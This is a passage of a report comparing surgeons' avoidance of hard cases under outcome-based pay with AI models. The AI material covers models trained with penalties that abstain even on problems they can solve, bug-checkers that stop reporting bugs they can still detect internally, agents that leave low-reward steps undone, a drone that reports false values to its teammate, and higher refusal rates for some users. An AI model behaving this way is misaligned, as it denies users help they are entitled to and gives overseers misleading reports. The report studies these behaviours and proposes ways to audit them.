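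Fong has no data from real surgeons. In the main numerical example, half of surgeons are good, and the contracts recover 42% of the benefit to patients that is lost when nobody scores surgeons. In other examples they recover between 22% and 64%, and the share is highest when good and bad surgeons' results are easiest to tell apart. Fong also assumes that the regulator always keeps its promises. Keeping them could be uncomfortable, because a bad surgeon can also earn tenure in the model and then has no reason to keep avoiding risky patients.

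In the model, if enough surgeons are good, or bad ones do little enough harm, the best policy is to give every surgeon tenure immediately and not score anyone.

### When to weaken the reward

| Design | Selection it counters | How agents can still respond |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed payment | Refusing costly cases, skimping on them and creaming | Overstate costs or save less |
| Reinsurance | Avoiding cases with extreme costs | Avoid predictable costs below the threshold, or prolong care above it |
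| Higher pay for hard groups | Avoiding or neglecting a whole group | Pick the easiest people in the group, or reclassify people |
| Enrolment incentives | Leaving a group out of the intake | Pick the easiest people in the group |
| Pay for percentile | Triage around a pass mark | Avoid pupils likely to fall behind their peers, or lower starting scores |
| Duty to accept | Open refusal | Skimp, deter applicants or find a pretext |
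| Random assignment | Refusing and attracting cases | Skimp |
| Fixed denominator | Refusing and excluding cases | Influence who gets onto the list |
| Fong's scoring rule | Refusals by surgeons with good records | Avoid risky patients while the score is low |

A payer can also make the reward for results smaller. In the earlier example, a success was worth $10,000 and the benchmark was a 90% chance of success. The surgeon lost an average of $200 by accepting a patient with an 80% chance. If a success were worth $8,000, the surgeon would break even. At $5,000, the surgeon would gain an average of $300 and operate, and the state would not need to know anything more about the patient.

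A smaller reward for success also reduces the surgeon's incentive to make an effort. If extra preparation costs the surgeon $900 and raises a patient's chance of success by 10 percentage points, it is worthwhile for the surgeon only if a success pays at least $9,000. With a smaller reward, patients whom the surgeon would have accepted anyway may get worse care.

A weaker reward is therefore better when agents can see difficulty that the payer cannot, the people they would refuse have much to gain, and a large reward would add little to the quality of the work. Surgery may sometimes meet these conditions, since Kolstad found that surgeons responded far more to learning their own results than to profit. The Dutch contracts suggest that the gains from a stronger reward may go mainly to easy cases. But if agents would do little without the reward, weakening it leads them to accept hard cases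 and then neglect them. A strong reward is safest where somebody else decides which cases count and the agent cannot easily predict which will fail.

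## AI agents that choose tasks, users and refusals

Developers can train a language model with reinforcement learning, in which a numerical reward strengthens the kinds of answer that score well. This raises the same problem as outcome-based pay if the model is allowed to decline questions. Its average score can rise because it answers better or because it attempts fewer hard questions. Researchers call declining to answer "abstention" and the share of questions a model answers its "coverage".

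### The price of a wrong answer

Rewards that pay 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else never make "I don't know" better than a guess. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, instead paid 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. A model with a chance *p* of being right then earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average by answering, which is more than zero when

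*p* > λ/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being correct is above 50%, and with λ = 10 that threshold rises to about 91%. This is the same as the surgeon's acceptance rule with a benchmark of λ/(1 + λ) and no fee or cost.

Mohamadi and colleagues call the method Reinforced Hesitation. They first tried it on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. A small model trained with no penalty for wrong answers almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

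The effect on competition maths was smaller. As the penalty rose from 0 to 10, wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75% and abstention rose from almost zero to 34%. Right answers therefore fell from about 89% to 63%, so the model lost roughly three right answers for each wrong one it avoided. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least three times as much harm as a right one does good.

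Mohamadi and colleagues recovered some of the lost answers by giving each problem to the most cautious model first. If it abstained, they passed the problem to the next most cautious, and so on down to the one trained without a penalty. This reached 90% accuracy on the maths problems with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem. Codman wanted local hospitals to refer hard cases in much the same way.

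### Models that stop answering

In *Honesty Is a Race* (November 2026), Bottman and Oblomkov found that the size of the penalty for a wrong answer can affect whether a model answers far more than the question does. They trained a small model on school maths problems. Before training, it was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so answering scored better on average than declining for any penalty below 2.34. They used penalties above and below that value, then tested the model on 500 new problems.

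| Penalty λ | Chance of being right above which answering pays | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

At the highest penalty, the model abstained even on problems it had solved eight times out of eight before training. Its chance of solving many of these must have been above 90%, so abstaining earned less than answering would have. At the low penalties it made the opposite mistake and still answered most of the problems where its chance of success was below the cut-off. Training seems to have changed the model's general tendency to answer much more than its judgement of individual problems.

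The third row shows a benefit of rewarding results. A penalty of 2.9 was slightly too high for the untrained model, but its accuracy passed 75% within 40 training steps, and it kept answering. At a penalty of 9.4, accuracy reached only 77% to 80% before the model stopped answering, which left almost no right answers for training to reward. A surgeon who refuses every high-risk patient similarly loses the chance to get better at treating them. The experiment used one small model, so larger models may stop answering at a different penalty.

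In October, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found an equally abrupt change in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. They used TruthRL, an existing training method that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. When abstaining also earned −1, the model answered nearly every question. At −0.9, the share of questions it answered dropped sharply, although answering still had a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the model had more than a 5% chance of being right.

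Further changes in the reward had little effect. The table gives the coverage of one 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of factual questions.

| Reward for abstaining | Chance above which answering pays | Natural Questions | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 51.7% | 19.5% | 73.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 50.6% | 19.7% | 72.7% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 47.0% | 23.2% | 72.7% |

The cut-off tripled, but coverage changed by less than 5 percentage points, and on PopQA it changed in the wrong direction. A developer who sets the reward therefore can't assume the model will apply the threshold the reward implies.

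Telling a model how its answers will be scored doesn't reliably make it abstain when it is likely to be wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of 2025 that the penalty for a wrong answer was up to 100 times the reward for a right one. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested the effects of a confidence threshold and of prompt wording separately, using 12 versions of small open models. The prompts told the models to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded 75%. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than 1 percentage point. Frequent abstention is therefore poor evidence that a model's decision to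 answer is based on its chance of being right. Moon also cites a study by Adam Kalai and colleagues in which four larger, leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four would have scored better by abstaining every time.

### Honest abstention and avoidance

A model abstains honestly when its answer would probably do the user more harm than good. It is avoiding a hard case when the answer would be worth having but abstaining scores better in training or suits whoever deployed the model. The difference therefore depends on how much a mistake would harm the user. An 80% chance of being right may be high enough if a doctor will check the answer, but far too low for someone about to take a dose of medicine.

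By this standard, the model was avoiding problems when it declined ones it could always solve, at least for a user who would lose little from a wrong answer. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the model declined them to protect its score. But as with a surgeon's refusal, whether this counts as avoidance depends on what happens to the user, and no motive is needed.

When a model refuses a question, unlike when a surgeon refuses a case, researchers can often find out what would have happened otherwise. Zhang and colleagues took the questions that models declined after TruthRL training and checked how the same models had answered them before it. On average, the original models had got 84% of these questions wrong, so about one refusal in six was on a question the original model had got right.

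Zhang and colleagues also distinguished giving better answers from choosing better questions to answer, much as earlier researchers did with surgeons' death rates. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right may be no better than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right, because the second might also reach 99% on the 5% it is surest of. They therefore compared error rates at the same coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered. As an alternative to training models to abstain, they used a separate program that estimated the chance that each answer was right and withheld those below a cut-off.

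With a good estimator, this program chose which answers to withhold about as well as TruthRL did. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering better. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model purely for accuracy and used the separate program to withhold answers, the combination's error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The user can also change the cut-off without any retraining.

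A model can avoid a hard case without saying "I don't know" by giving an easy answer that nobody can check. In another experiment, Bottman and Oblomkov trained two models to judge whether short programs contained a bug. Calling a program correct earned a reward of 0.3 whether or not it was correct. Reporting a bug earned a reward only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed. At the models' initial success rates, bug reports earned about 0.285 on average. Before training, the models identified about two-thirds of the faulty programs. Afterwards, one identified none and the other identified 3%.

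The models may still have been able to tell the difference. Bottman and Oblomkov examined ten models that had collapsed in this way on a logic task with the same kind of reward. Before the training, they had fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. After the training, the probe still ranked a random pair of true and false cases correctly 92% to 99% of the time, so the distinction remained in the models' internal activity even though their answers no longer reflected it.

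### Which tasks models choose

These experiments gave a model one question at a time. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead had 20 models from ten companies choose between two tasks and then start on the one they picked. Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a stable tendency to choose one kind of task, and take no position on whether the models experience anything.

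In one test, the models chose between a task and a version twice as long. They picked the short version more often when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models. In another test, the models chose between Quora-style questions and tended to avoid those to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. This effect is equivalent to picking the other question about 86% of the time, other things being equal. Given a choice of professional work, the models favoured scientific and technical tasks over real estate, retail and finance.

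Users sometimes need to hear unwelcome truths, so this tendency could do harm in a service that let models pick their own questions. But the experiment did not measure avoidance of hard cases as this report defines them. The models received no pay for success, risked no loss from failure and could not refuse both tasks. Technical work was also not the easiest kind on offer. Wang and colleagues add that AI models labelled the questions, and that something else about those questions might explain the choices. They also cite an attempt by other researchers to improve models' work by offering them preferred outcomes, which had no reliable effect.

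*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested incentives closer to those in the earlier examples. Three AI agents had five rounds to divide up a project with three compulsory steps, and each agent could claim one step. Each step had a reward and took a set amount of time. The instructions told the agents to seek rewards and also to consider the system's interest. In the harshest version, all three steps took four hours, but one had a reward of 5 and the other two had rewards of 1. The agents knew that the project would fail if any step was left unclaimed.

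All three runs of that version failed because the agents kept leaving the low-reward steps to one another, although an assignment that covered every step was always available. The result shows that such avoidance can happen, but not how common it is, because there were only three runs and the instructions encouraged reward-seeking. A coordinator that assigned one step to each agent would have prevented this failure.

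In another of their experiments, two simulated drones explored a grid, and only the first could see what each square was worth. Its instructions put the team's total score ahead of its own. In eight runs, 72 of the 128 values it reported to the second drone were false. In one round, it reported a square worth 2 as worth 0 and a square worth 1 as worth 2. The second drone took the square worth 1, leaving the better one for the first. A hospital dividing a waiting list with a rival could keep the easy patients in the same way, by describing them as hard and the hard patients as easy.

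Reputation might restrain such behaviour or encourage it. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a market in which AI agents bid for jobs, train to improve their skills and earn public ratings. Across many versions of the market, linking pay to the quality of the work raised clients' average benefit from 0.31 to 0.66 on the researchers' scale. Agents also tended to spend more time training, though this effect was weaker and depended on how the ratings worked.

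In the main experiments, quality depended on the agent's skill at a type of job, not on differences between jobs of that type, so the agents had no hidden hard jobs to avoid. In a real market, an agent that could tell which of two similar-looking jobs would go badly could protect its rating by bidding only on the other. This is an inference from the evidence on human professionals, and the simulation did not test it.

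### Which users get an answer

A system that declines some questions can also serve some people less often than others. Erik Jones and colleagues showed in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) that letting a classifier abstain when it was unsure could raise its average accuracy while widening the accuracy gap between groups. For some groups, accuracy fell as the classifier abstained more, because it could be wrong with high confidence about people who did not fit the usual pattern in the data. The study used image and text classifiers that predate today's chatbots.

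Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara asked chatbots the same factual questions after short descriptions of different invented users in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024). Claude 3 Opus, a leading model at the time, refused nearly 11% of questions when the user was described as less educated and a non-native English speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no description. Because the questions were identical, their difficulty cannot explain the gap. But real users rarely introduce themselves with a biography, so the rates don't measure how often the model refused real people.

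Wang and colleagues tested 20 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models tended to choose well-written questions over badly written ones. They had a weaker tendency to choose questions that suggested a sophisticated asker over a naive one. They slightly tended to avoid questions specific to one culture, but favoured questions written in a distressed tone. Because the models were choosing between two questions, the results do not show that they would refuse the less favoured user. The results do suggest that a service that let a model choose whom to answer first could put people who write poorly at a disadvantage.

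### Paying for a resolution

In commercial services, the company selling the AI system receives the money. Intercom introduced a price of $0.99 per "resolution" for its customer-service agent, Fin, in 2023. Its terms have distinguished a "confirmed resolution", in which the customer says the answer helped, from an "assumed resolution", in which the customer leaves without asking for more help. Zendesk, a competitor, began charging for "automated resolutions" in 2024, and has waited for 72 hours without activity before deciding whether a conversation counts.

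A customer who stops replying may have had the problem solved or may have given up. Suppose 100 customers each bring a difficult problem to an AI agent paid per resolution. The agent solves 20 of the problems, 30 customers give up without saying so, and 50 ask for a person. If every silent departure counts as a resolution, the seller reports a resolution rate of 50% and bills for 50 resolutions, although the agent solved only 20 problems. The seller can reduce this error by having a person or another AI model review the conversations before billing.

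This kind of price gives the seller little reason to refuse hard requests. If a conversation costs the seller $0.10 to run and a resolution brings in $0.99, an attempt pays whenever the chance of a counted resolution is above about 10%. In terms of the training reward, the seller's λ is only about 0.11. The greater danger is that the agent keeps working with customers it can't help, because their wasted time costs the seller nothing. Hard requests would become worth refusing if they took much longer and so cost more to run. At $0.50 a conversation, the break-even chance would rise to about 51%.

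The business that buys an agent can usually influence which requests reach it. Intercom's customers, for example, can set rules for when its agent, Fin, joins a conversation and when it hands over to a person. Intercom therefore reports Fin's "involvement rate", the share of conversations it joins, separately from its resolution rate within those conversations. If Fin joins 50% of conversations and resolves 80% of those, it resolves 40% of the total. Another agent that joins 90% and resolves 60% of those resolves 54% of the total. A buyer who compared only the resolution rates would choose the agent that resolves fewer conversations overall. These examples show what the pricing rewards, but they are not evidence that any seller has manipulated its figures.

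Medicare is running a related experiment called the ACCESS model, which CMS announced in December 2025 with a start in July 2026. It pays organizations to use technology, which need not be AI, in caring for people with long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression. The organizations receive regular payments but earn the full amount only if enough of their patients reach measurable targets, such as lower blood pressure.

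The model sets many targets relative to each patient's starting point, which removes some of the reason to avoid people who begin in poor health, but there is still an advantage in enrolling people who are likely to improve. Someone who owns a smartphone, answers messages and takes tablets regularly is a better prospect than someone with the same blood pressure who does none of these things. An unusually high first reading would also tend to fall without any treatment, as penalized hospitals' readmission rates did after an unlucky year. Both are predictions from the payment rule, and it is too early to know whether either has happened because the first patients will not have completed a year of care until mid-2027.

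### How far the comparison with professionals goes

AI systems can hold something like a surgeon's private estimate of a case's difficulty. Well before anyone checked the answers, the probes and estimators described above predicted which ones were likely to be wrong. Researchers have not shown a deployed AI system using such an estimate to protect its score or its seller's income. A model's estimate is much easier to obtain than a surgeon's, because a developer can read part of it from the model's internal activity, but a buyer without access to the model depends on the seller for it.

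Thresholds affect both professionals and AI models. Schools concentrate on pupils near the pass mark because teachers work out who they are. Training with a penalty adjusts a model over thousands of examples, without any such calculation by the model, and a penalty set for hard questions can stop it answering easy ones. Professionals can also respond to a new payment rule the day it begins, whereas a model keeps its old tendencies until somebody retrains it or changes how the service uses it. When New York stopped counting patients in shock, for example, cardiologists could start treating more of them immediately.

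In contract theory, a payment scheme for people has to be good enough that they accept the job, and has to compensate them for risk. A model cannot turn down its training, so a developer can give it whatever reward works best. But the developer still has to measure the result, so work that the reward leaves out can suffer, as the builder's courtesy did in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example. The seller is still an ordinary agent, with costs, income and a choice of which business to accept. A customer's contract with the seller can be well designed even if the seller's training reward for the model is not, and vice versa.

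The order of rewards may matter more for models than for people. In their logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov first rewarded a model only for answers it could prove, then switched to a reward that made bluffing more attractive. The model still gave the honest answer at least 67% of the time. When they trained the same starting model on the second reward from the start, it gave the honest answer only 4% to 15% of the time. A developer might train a model to answer well before penalizing its mistakes heavily, though these experiments did not test how that sequence affects abstention.

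A bigger difference between AI agents and human professionals is that a company can run thousands of copies of one model. If one surgeon refuses a patient, another with a different temperament may accept, but if one copy of a model declines a question, the others will probably decline it too. Switching companies may not help much, since Wang and colleagues found that different models ranked types of question in similar orders, with a typical correlation of 0.79. The risk that all agents avoid the same hard cases is an inference from this, and some evidence counts against it. A model's output varies between attempts, so when a model abstained on a logic puzzle, Mohamadi and colleagues could ask it again, which raised accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%.

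Copying also affects competition. In the simulated job market, the agents with the best ratings took much of the work because they could do several jobs at once. Chiu and colleagues found that earnings became far more equal when the market had 64 types of job instead of one, because agents could then specialize. If a dominant agent avoided certain jobs, the clients offering them would have fewer alternatives than patients refused by one of many surgeons.

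Two other differences make avoidance easier to prevent with AI agents. A computer system can record every request, including those it declines, whereas nobody kept a list of the patients New York's surgeons turned away. An operator can also assign tasks to a model at random, or rerun a declined task with abstention switched off, without having to operate on a patient. However, the seller may keep the records to itself, and a model that has to attempt a task can still do it badly.

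### Scoring every assigned task

The natural way to apply a fixed denominator to an AI system is to score it on every task it was assigned, including those it refuses. But treating a refusal the same as a wrong answer would encourage guessing, so the score also has to distinguish between the two.

| | Cautious system | Bold system |
|---|---|---|
| Requests answered | 700 | 1,000 |
| Right | 630 | 750 |
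| Wrong | 70 | 250 |
| Success rate on requests answered | 90% | 75% |
| Right answers per 1,000 requests | 630 | 750 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs as much as a right one is worth | 560 | 500 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs half as much | 595 | 625 |

The cautious system has a higher success rate but gives fewer right answers than the bold one. Which is better depends on how much harm a mistake does, and the company can judge that better than the seller. The company should also check whether anyone else solved the 300 requests that the cautious system declined.

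A record of refusals should include the request, the reason given, and who or what dealt with it next. It should also cover requests that a routing rule sent elsewhere, because otherwise a seller or buyer can divert hard cases before they reach the AI system without the record showing it. If a service charges per resolution, an auditor can contact a random sample of the customers who stopped replying and ask whether the problem was solved.

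An auditor can compare refusal rates between groups of users. If a system refuses 5% of requests from native English speakers and 15% from everyone else, the two groups may be asking for different things. To check, the auditor can resubmit the same requests with the description of the user removed or changed, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues did, and rewrite badly written requests without changing their meaning. If refusal rates still differ when the requests ask for the same thing, the content of the requests cannot be the cause.

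The operator could estimate how many declined requests the system could have handled by making it answer a random sample of them. The operator should withhold those answers from users until someone checks them, since some of the refusals will have been right. This takes staff time and works only for tasks whose answers someone can check. It also misses people who never made a request because the system had failed them before.
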